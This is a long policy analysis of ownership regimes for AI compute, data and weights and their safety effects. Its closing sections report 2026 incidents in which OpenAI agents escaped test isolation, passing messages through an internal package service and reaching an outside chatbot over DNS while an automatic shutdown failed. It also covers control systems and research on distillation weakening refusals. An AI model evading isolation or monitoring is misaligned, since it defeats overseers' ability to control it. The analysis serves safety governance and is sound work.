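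Such rules favour companies that can commit money early, and some of the projects that dropped out in Ohio may have been genuine but short of cash. The rules have not made connections freely tradable. A connection usually belongs to a site, so a company must buy or rent the site to get it, much as broadcasters in the 1920s bought a station for its frequency. Several bitcoin-mining companies secured power before the rush, so they now rent sites to AI firms.

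### What the four questions predict

Compute has become far more valuable, which raises both the gain from controlling it and the reward for smuggling it. Higher value alone therefore does not predict more secure rights over it.

The cost of excluding unauthorised users is a better guide to which rights the state will keep, and that cost is falling unevenly. Software can check a chip's location cheaply, but identifying the real customer behind a chain of resellers and shell companies still takes investigators. The government will therefore probably come to control chip exports more firmly than the renting of compute. One test will be whether many data centres apply for licences before the February deadline or divide their Chinese customers among separate sites.

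Few parties have to agree on the rules for compute. One company designs most of the chips, and a handful of others make them and the machines that produce them. The US government can change the rules for all of these companies at once, which nobody can do for millions of authors. It does need the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate on the machines, and the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is meant to get them to do so.

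The US government, as enforcer, is the least predictable part of this system. It banned the H20 and then allowed it, and it agreed to license the H200 in the same year that Congress moved to ban better chips. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. An outside expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) called this unprecedented. An operator deciding whether to build in Malaysia cannot know which part of the government will set the terms in two years, and insecure rights discourage investment, as they did on the western range.

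Private ownership of chips looks secure, but the government will probably keep adding conditions on where they go and who may rent them. There is about a 60 per cent chance that US rules will, by the end of 2028, require most newly exported AI chips to report their location electronically. The chance would be higher if the Chip Security Act became law and Nvidia's location software worked for its foreign customers, and lower if Congress dropped the act or the Commerce Department settled for scheduled audits.

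## Possible regimes for data and weights, and what each means for safety

Chips have clear owners, but the basic rules for owning training data and model weights are still unsettled. In the United States, the most likely outcome is that developers will be allowed to train on any text they obtain lawfully, site owners will restrict access where they can, and the leading developers will keep their weights secret while others publish theirs. This alone would do little to prevent harm. Safety depends more on who can obtain a few small hazardous datasets and who pays when a model harms someone.

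### Four regimes for training data

Under free use, a developer may train on anything it can lawfully access and owes rights holders nothing. This requires appeals courts to accept Judge Alsup's view of training and Congress not to override it. According to Klaassen, the Justice Department argued in a September filing in publishers' suit against OpenAI that a duty to license everything would make training impermissible.

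Free use could make developers more open about their training data, because publishing a list of training texts would no longer give plaintiffs evidence to sue them. But people may also write less. Dai and colleagues point out that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after chatbots spread. Future models may therefore have fewer expert corrections to learn from.

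Consent-based licensing requires a developer to get permission before using someone's data. A 2025 Senate bill would have made this a legal requirement. According to the National Law Review, anyone whose data a company used without express, prior consent could have claimed their actual damages, three times the company's profits from the data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. A million claimants at $1,000 each would cost a developer $1 billion.

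A strict rule could also protect the companies that trained their models before it took effect. In S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that one proposal might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI".

A compulsory licence lets developers train without consent at a price the state sets. A levy is simpler because nobody would need to trace which works a model had used. The state might take 1 per cent of each developer's revenue and pass it to collecting societies. Congress created its first compulsory licence for music in 1909, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that makers of piano rolls did not need composers' permission. Congress could do something similar for AI if the courts left publishers unpaid and it wanted to compensate them without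 stopping the technology. For now, the White House has suggested voluntary collective licensing and would leave fair use to the courts, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

Private barriers, such as login walls and blocking services, need no new law and work whatever the courts decide about copying. But they stop outside researchers as well as AI companies, and the largest developers keep the copies they made before the barriers went up.

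These regimes will overlap, because an owner can put up a paywall under any of them. There is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 US law will clearly allow training on lawfully obtained text, a 15 per cent chance that it will generally require consent, and a 5 per cent chance that Congress will have passed a compulsory licence or levy. The remaining 30 per cent is the chance that courts will still be divided, in which case private barriers would matter most. A consent rule would become more likely if an appeals court accepted lost training fees as harm in a case about a generative model.

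### Would dearer data slow dangerous development?

A consent rule or a high licence fee would make training more expensive, which might slow the development of dangerous models. How much it slows them depends on the size of the fee relative to a developer's other costs.

Suppose a leading developer has $10 billion to spend on a model and must now pay $1 billion of it for data. It has 10 per cent less to spend on compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, the developer makes up the loss in

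log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 years

or about eight weeks. A startup with $500 million could not pay the fee at all. The fee would therefore delay the leader by weeks and shut out the startup. Fewer developers might be easier to supervise, but each would also have more power over customers and governments.

Developers in permissive countries would not pay for licenses. The Justice Department warned that requiring developers to license data would help foreign adversaries "who are not so encumbered". A law that also covered imported models would remove much of these developers' advantage in the American market, but it would not affect a foreign government that wanted a model for its own use. If the developers most willing to take precautions were also the ones paying for licenses, more expensive data could increase the overall risk.

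Higher prices for human writing would also make distillation more attractive, since a model's answers generally aren't protected by copyright. The increases would mostly affect text like novels and newspapers, while much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon is in open scientific papers and public databases. The case for raising the price of data as a safety measure is therefore weak.

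### Removing hazardous text before training

A more direct method is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would keep models from learning much about topics related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of hazardous topics and let through those with too few to be flagged, which were more than 90 per cent of the total. A small language model then classified the rest as hazardous or ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

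The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000.

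Filtering does not stop a model from using text it is given. The filtered models answered well when researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text together.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, training on unfiltered data would have matched the filtered model's grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was only about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew, which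 is encouraging because leading models are far larger.

Later evidence on retraining is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The filtered models were worse at predictions about viruses and about as good at everything else. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

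That estimate assumes the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the harder part, since the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rare expertise. But the missing protein data came from a public database. Even if a larger model cost a thousand times as much to retrain, the total would be about $80,000, well within a criminal group's budget. Filtering therefore protects a published model mainly when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

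Private barriers could help with a new and dangerous biological dataset, because its owner can vet users and turn some away, which takes little effort compared with guarding the whole web. The owner would still have to admit vaccine researchers, who need some of the same data, and could not recall copies already in circulation.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the value of filtering is uncertain where harmful and useful skills are closely connected, as they are in cybersecurity. A model that has never read about software flaws will be poor at fixing them. O'Brien and colleagues add that removing toxic text does not reliably make a model behave better, perhaps because toxic behavior, unlike virology, does not require precise knowledge.

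### Which data regimes make filtering easier

Developers can leave text out of their training data under any data regime, and filtering takes little computation. Outsiders have no way to check what was filtered. Several leading developers say they filter hazardous material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

Unlike a flat levy, consent rules and compulsory licences create records, because someone has to be paid for each work. The proposed CLEAR Act would require developers to give notice of the copyrighted works in their training data, and IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that owners could sue developers who did not. The act covers only registered works and certain old sound recordings, so an unregistered laboratory protocol on a blog would not appear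 in the notices. Ownership records also don't show whether a text is dangerous.

A strict consent rule could have prevented the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. Its training data was equivalent to about 4.2 million books of 130,000 tokens each. Licensing that much text at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title would have cost about $21 billion. Without an exception for research, like the one in European law, a consent rule would leave safety experiments to the companies that can afford the data.

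The most useful rule would require large developers to tell a regulator how they filter training data, how much they remove and how their models perform on hazardous topics. Any regime could adopt it, whoever gets paid. Developers should not publish the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

### Keeping weights secret

Leading developers will probably keep their weights secret as long as selling access earns more than giving the model away. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the most capable American model on sale at the end of 2028 will have unpublished weights. A sharp fall in the profit from selling access would lower that probability.

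Secrecy lets a developer watch how people use a model, correct faults for everyone at once and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. All of this ends if someone steals the weights and publishes them. With a 4 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is

1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> ≈ 18 per cent

Five years would be long enough to prepare for many kinds of misuse, for instance by improving vaccines or fixing software. But other developers may publish a model with similar abilities much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues warn that open-weight models may keep spreading leading models' dangerous abilities within months. Guarding a model's weights is therefore most useful when the model is far more capable than any that people can download.

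Secrecy also leaves the public dependent on the developer's account of a model. Outsiders can query a hosted model, but some research on how it works requires access to the weights.

### A legal right against distillation

Congress could let a developer sue anyone who trained a competing model on its model's answers, even if that person had never agreed to the developer's terms of service. No federal statute now creates special rights in AI systems, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

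The main bills would punish foreign distillers instead of creating such a right. The BLADE Act would direct the government to identify and expose them, and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act takes a similar approach, with a public list of offenders (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). A bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The earlier forecast therefore remains a four in five chance that no general right will exist by the end of 2028.

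A general right to control distillation would bind American startups and universities much more tightly than a Chinese company willing to use false accounts. It might help safety by letting developers license distillation on the condition that the new model keeps certain safeguards, which would be valuable if copies tend to lose them.

Distillation unavoidably loses some safeguards, because a model trained on another model's answers does not acquire the separate programs a developer may run to screen questions and answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that distillers can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. A student model could, however, learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests.

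Experiments suggest that student models don't learn this habit reliably. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that trying to pass on the safe behaviour of OpenAI's o1-mini made the students less safe.

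*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed results. In one privacy test, distilled models leaked information in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for ordinary models trained to follow instructions. But the distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for the ordinary models.

Rare behaviour may be the easiest to lose in distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models that almost always refused to answer when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' written answers picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could pick up much more. Requests for help with weapons are also rare in ordinary use, so a distiller that collects mostly ordinary answers may copy few of the refusals.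 However, an artificial trigger is an imperfect stand-in for a real safeguard.

None of this shows what happens when a company distils a leading model using millions of exchanges with it. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test whether distillation strips safeguards and how much it adds to dangerous abilities. Until the Center does so, a distilled model should have to pass its own safety tests, whatever the original model's safety record.

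### Open release

Open release needs only one capable developer that gains more from wide use than from selling access, or a government willing to fund the release. Chinese companies already meet the first condition, so open models will probably stay within about a year of the best closed ones through 2028. The chance of this is perhaps 80 per cent, and it would fall if China began refusing export licences for its strongest models.

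*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sets out the arguments for and against releasing model weights openly. Its account of the dangers is more credible because its co-author Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has an interest in open release. A developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, trace misuse to a particular user, or make anyone install a correction. Users can remove the model's safeguards deliberately, and may weaken them by accident when they adapt it to harmless tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) likewise found that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track.

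In return, outsiders can check the developer's claims, study the model's internal workings and test it with the same tools an attacker would use. Defenders can run the model on their own machines when they investigate a cyberattack. Tse and colleagues also argue that the largest models are expensive to run and modify, so the greatest danger comes from well-resourced attackers. This cost barrier will weaken as chips get cheaper and smaller models improve.

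Much of the scrutiny does not require giving everyone the weights. A developer could give them to selected universities and government institutes under contract, although it might leave out its harshest critics. Waiting to publish also has value, because a developer can never take back a published model.

Suppose publishing a model has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a net loss of 50. Publishing now is worth

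0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

on average. If six months of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The developer should wait even though immediate publication would do more good than harm on average. The argument depends on the tests being able to detect the danger. It has little force for a model no more capable than one already available to download, because keeping the new one secret would prevent very little.

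### State control

Under state control, a government decides who may hold or publish dangerous weights, and in the extreme case takes custody of them. American lawmakers are considering milder versions. A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

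A government can consider harm to the public that a developer would ignore, and its security agencies can help defend weights against foreign spies. But it needs experts who can tell a dangerous model from a merely powerful one. Nepal's government took over village forests that it could not guard, and people cut them down faster. A state that claimed authority over weights without the staff to inspect data centres could similarly weaken developers' sense of responsibility while providing little oversight of its own.

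A shutdown order can stop a model on a company's servers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded, so the power to block a model has to apply before its weights are published. Under secret state custody, officials could also use a powerful model for surveillance or to stay in power, and few outsiders would be able to object.

There is about a one in three chance that by the end of 2028 a federal law will let an agency block the release of a model on safety grounds. Another serious incident involving a model that escaped its developer's control would raise the chance, and opposition from the White House would lower it.

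### Access for safety researchers

The contractual bans on reverse engineering that *Shadow Derivatives* describes can also stop people from testing models for dangers. A researcher who sends thousands of strange requests, or tries to make a model break its own rules, may look just like a distiller. The developer can close the researcher's account, and a cautious university may not let its staff risk a lawsuit.

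Technical defences can have the same effect. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation, to protect its models' reasoning from distillers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Researchers also alter earlier parts of conversations to see how a model behaves in situations that rarely arise naturally.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbour to people who do safety research in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers. They would also protect the researchers from losing their accounts, with independent review of who qualified. The account protection matters because a developer can close an account much more quickly than it can sue, and doesn't need a judge to do so.

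Someone trying to distill a model might pose as a researcher, but limits on use would slow them down. If each approved project could make 50,000 requests, collecting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would take 320 fake projects. Approved researchers could also agree not to train competing models on the answers.

A voluntary promise is weak protection for researchers, because a developer can withdraw it after an embarrassing finding. A statutory safe harbour would be stronger, and the anti-distillation bills are a natural place for one. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues for changing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The bill's sponsors could add a safe harbour and keep all of its sanctions on foreign companies.

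### Why ownership needs liability

Owning a model's weights gives a developer good reason to protect its future profits, but if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital, the developer does not bear the patients' losses. Without liability, it will therefore spend too little on all precautions, as it does on security against theft.

Suppose a precaution costs 20 and lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. The disaster would cost the developer 500 and other people 9,500. The precaution would save the developer only 2.5 on average, so the developer does not buy it, even though it would save everyone combined 50. If the law made the developer pay for all the harm, the precaution would save the developer the full 50, and the developer would buy it. Fence-in rules on the Great Plains worked this way by making a cow's owner pay for the corn it ate.

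Liability works less well when the harm exceeds the developer's wealth. If the developer has assets of 3,000, it cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it at most 15 and it will again decline to spend 20. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that must pay the claims has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. For disasters too large for any insurer, the government has to require the precaution directly.

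Liability for openly released models is a harder problem, because a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and the developer earns little from the people who use its model well. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might stop publishing even models that did far more good than harm. A duty of reasonable care would fit better. A developer would pay if it published a model without testing it or filtering out plainly hazardous material, but not for every crime a stranger committed with it.

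The Senate draft includes a duty of care for AI companies. How much protection it adds will depend on whether victims can sue for damages and on which state laws it replaces. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. There is perhaps a one in four chance that by the end of 2028 a federal law will give victims of AI accidents or misuse a clear claim against careless developers. The chance would rise if the Senate's duty of care reached a floor vote with a right to sue, and fall if Congress overrode state liability laws without replacing them.

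## Possible regimes for compute, and what each means for safety

Liability deters only developers that expect victims to sue and can afford to pay them. Control over compute can work before harm occurs, because nobody can train a leading model without thousands of chips that outsiders can find and count. Through 2028 the United States will most likely keep private ownership with export licences, which limits where chips go but leaves American developers free to use their chips as they choose. Stricter regimes limit how developers use chips, so they depend on inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing.

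### An unrestricted private market

Without export controls or conditions on use, chips would go to whoever paid the most. Smuggling would end, and a university in Brazil could buy on the same terms as one in Boston. Safety would depend on each owner's caution and on liability. Any government with enough money could assemble a large cluster, so a company or country that slowed down would have no way to hold back the others.

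According to Semafor, accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, dismiss the idea that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will inevitably destroy humanity. But *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

### Private ownership with export licences

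The present system can keep a hostile government short of compute and give American developers time. If export controls keep Chinese companies a year behind, an American developer could spend three extra months on testing and still be nine months ahead, though the controls do not require it to use the time that way.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also favours both working with China on safety and keeping the export controls. Over time, the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which the United States would have no say over.

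### Licensed large-scale use

Under this regime, a developer would need approval for a large training run or have to meet conditions during the run. Some developers now ask for something similar. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for mandatory safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models. Amodei's legislative proposals include outside audits and a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors.

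Lifland and colleagues describe four forms the rules could take:

- A temporary ban on improving the most capable models.
- Minimum shares of compute for other purposes, such as 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research.
- A rule that developers may use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine.
- A limit on total risk, which independent assessors would judge.

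They consider the limit on risk the best of these if a government could run it well, but also the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse, because risk assessments are subjective. Their example is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. A real limit would have to be far lower, and nobody can yet estimate such small risks reliably.

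The share of its compute that a company spends on each kind of work is easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Their example company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making its models more capable, and they would cap this share at 15 per cent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which they think is too short to prevent a disaster without further measures.

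A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The cut from 64 to 15 per cent reduces the compute for this work by a factor of 4.3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a company's total compute grew as fast, it would be back where it started in

ln 4.3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.9 years

Auditors would also have to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by making companies publish nearly everything their safety compute produces. A company that disguised other work as safety research would then be giving that work to its competitors.

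### A capped total with tradable permits

A government could instead cap a country's total compute and issue tradable permits for shares of the total. Suppose the cap is 100 units and two laboratories, Elm and Fir, want compute. Elm values each unit at 4 and can use up to 90. Fir values each unit at 6 but has only enough staff to use 70. Before the cap, Elm used 80 units and Fir used 20.

If the government gives permits away according to past use, as it did with grazing land in 1934, Elm gets 80 and Fir 20. Fir then wants to buy 50 of Elm's permits, and any price between 4 and 6 suits both. At 5, Fir pays Elm 250. If the government auctions the permits, as it does with radio spectrum, the price rises to 4, at which Elm is indifferent. Fir buys 70, Elm takes the other 30, and the government collects 400.

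| Method | Elm's gain | Fir's gain | Government revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits, no trading | 320 | 120 | 0 | 440 |
| Free permits, traded at 5 | 370 | 170 | 0 | 540 |
| Auction at 4 | 0 | 140 | 400 | 540 |

Once the laboratories can trade permits, each ends up with the same compute under free allocation as under an auction. But free allocation gives them 400 that the public would otherwise collect, with most of it going to Elm, so both have reason to lobby for free allocation. They also have reason to run as many chips as they can before the cut-off date, since recorded use earns permits. If a government announced such a rule in advance, it could speed up the development it meant to slow.

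Neither method puts the compute where it is safest. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whoever emits it, a unit of compute is more dangerous when a careless laboratory uses it. Suppose Fir does little testing, so each unit it uses imposes an expected harm of 4 on other people, while each of Elm's imposes 1. After trading or an auction, the total harm is 310 and the net benefit is 230. With free permits and no trading, the harm is only 160 and the net benefit is 280, so the trade that made both laboratories richer leaves society 50 worse off.

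A charge equal to the expected harm would solve this. Fir would then bid at most 2 and Elm 3, so Elm would get 90 units and Fir 10, for a net benefit of 290. Since nobody can measure harm per unit that precisely, a government would need a cruder rule. For example, it could combine the cap with a licence by letting only developers that pass a safety audit hold permits.

How much a cap on compute helps safety also depends on which uses it covers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances to make AI more efficient, and covers only the running of models for consumers, because a cap on training would hurt research. A safety policy would need to cover training as well, since that is where models gain most of their new abilities.

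### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the most ambitious proposal for a cap in *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries cap their production of robots and compute and auction permits. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the cap lets production grow fourfold a year and allows the United States the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips in 2032. The reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

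Governments would pay out the permit revenue as a citizen's dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and adds that a tax on permits is harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. The dividend would share the income from compute, but the same few owners would still hold the chips and have as much power over compute as before.

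Critics also worry about secret projects and intrusive policing. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that a project with illegal compute would struggle to stay undetected. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government could not get round the rules with ordinary consumer computers, because it would need 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world and could not gather them secretly. Inspectors can therefore leave home computers alone for now. If production of consumer hardware doubled, however, Plan A might require permits for some of those chips too, or new designs that cannot train AI.

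### How fast a cap loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a cap of *C* operations allows as much after *t* years as

*C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

operations would have allowed at the start.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, also from 2024 research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reexamined the sources of algorithmic progress and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold over ten years, or 2.3-fold a year. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

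| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a fixed cap allows ten times as much | What a cap of 100 must fall to after three years to keep its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 13 |
| 2.3 times | 2.8 | 9 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A fixed cap would still slow development a great deal. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer's effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. Under a fixed cap it grows only ninefold, but under Plan A's cap, which rises fourfold a year, it could grow 144-fold. The plan's safety therefore depends mainly on its rules for research.

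*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that efficiency gains are much larger for big training runs. For a tiny run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over the decade may have been only 20 times, so a cap that kept everyone to small runs would last longer than the table suggests. But most of the measured progress came from a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. A cap might therefore work for years and then become much less effective after one discovery.

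The estimates also rely mostly on data from before AI systems did much AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. If so, the true rate may be near or above the top of the range.

If a government sold permanent permits and later tried to cut them, their holders would demand compensation. Permits should therefore shrink on a schedule that buyers know before the first sale.

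### What inspectors would have to find

A low limit on training runs would stay effective for longer but be harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. Member countries would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, at first through inspectors with physical access. The inspectors would start by checking whether chips were training new models or running old ones.

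The proposal calls verification practical because leading models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But far fewer chips could exceed its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, about 80 H100s would do so in a year, and a company could hide the ten servers needed to hold them in an ordinary office building. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but to enforce this limit they would also need a reliable record of who held nearly every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise warns that monitoring must cover more compute as efficiency improves, or start out very broad.

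A treaty also needs a penalty for cheating. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists mutually assured compute destruction among the plan's main ideas. Each side would be able to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the agreement. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a war.

### A state or international pool

In a pool, one or more governments would own the chips and decide who could use them. Many countries already do this on a small scale when they give academics time on public supercomputers. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. By September 2026, Miotti wanted governments to ban superintelligence outright (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

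A national pool could have the opposite aim. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued the next year that such a project could provoke rivals to sabotage it. Government ownership makes AI safer only if the government is more cautious than the companies it replaces.

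A pool also has to ration compute without prices. A committee choosing among research proposals would invite the same kind of lobbying as the old radio hearings did.

### The case for and against concentrated control

If ten laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance a year of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one accident a year is about 18 per cent. A single organisation running a shared pool of compute with the same care would have a 2 per cent chance, and it might take more care because it would have no competitor to beat. Inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and a government that wanted to stop a dangerous run would know which organisation to approach.

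If there is also a 5 per cent chance a year that the people in charge of the pool use its models to seize power or stay in office, the total risk is about 7 per cent, still lower than 18 per cent. But after an accident at one of ten laboratories, the others can help contain the damage. If a government holds nearly all the compute and abuses it, nobody else has comparable models to resist or even detect the abuse.

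Companies can also turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Luo Yidan (罗亦丹, 2026), a reporter at the *Beijing News*, accepts that the recent accidents at AI companies are real, but points out that the companies calling for a slowdown already have a lead, which a freeze would protect. Luo concludes that the rules must treat every company alike, which is harder to ensure when the leaders help write them.

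The third danger is that one fault can disable every safeguard. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all had access to that service and also used it to reach the internet. A world pool with shared systems would have this weakness on a larger scale.

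Having one inspector oversee several private owners would keep much of the benefit with less danger of abuse. The inspector could order any of them to halt but would have no models of its own to misuse.

### When an owner would stop its own models

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence of how well an owner can halt its own work. After the July break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI will not pass the expense on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

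On 20 September another agent was trying to identify the author of an article when it found a gap in its training environment. It sent its question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Luo adds that staff were confused about whether to pause the run. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

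OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop models quickly. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. It works on the servers that generate the output, so researchers do not have to build a stop command into each program. This greatly shortens the technical delay, but deciding to intervene still takes a person time. The system also works only on OpenAI's own chips, so it would not stop a model that had copied its weights elsewhere.

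Compute owners are most likely to pause training when they would lose little by it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A developer that short of compute loses less by pausing, because it can use some of the same chips to serve paying customers.

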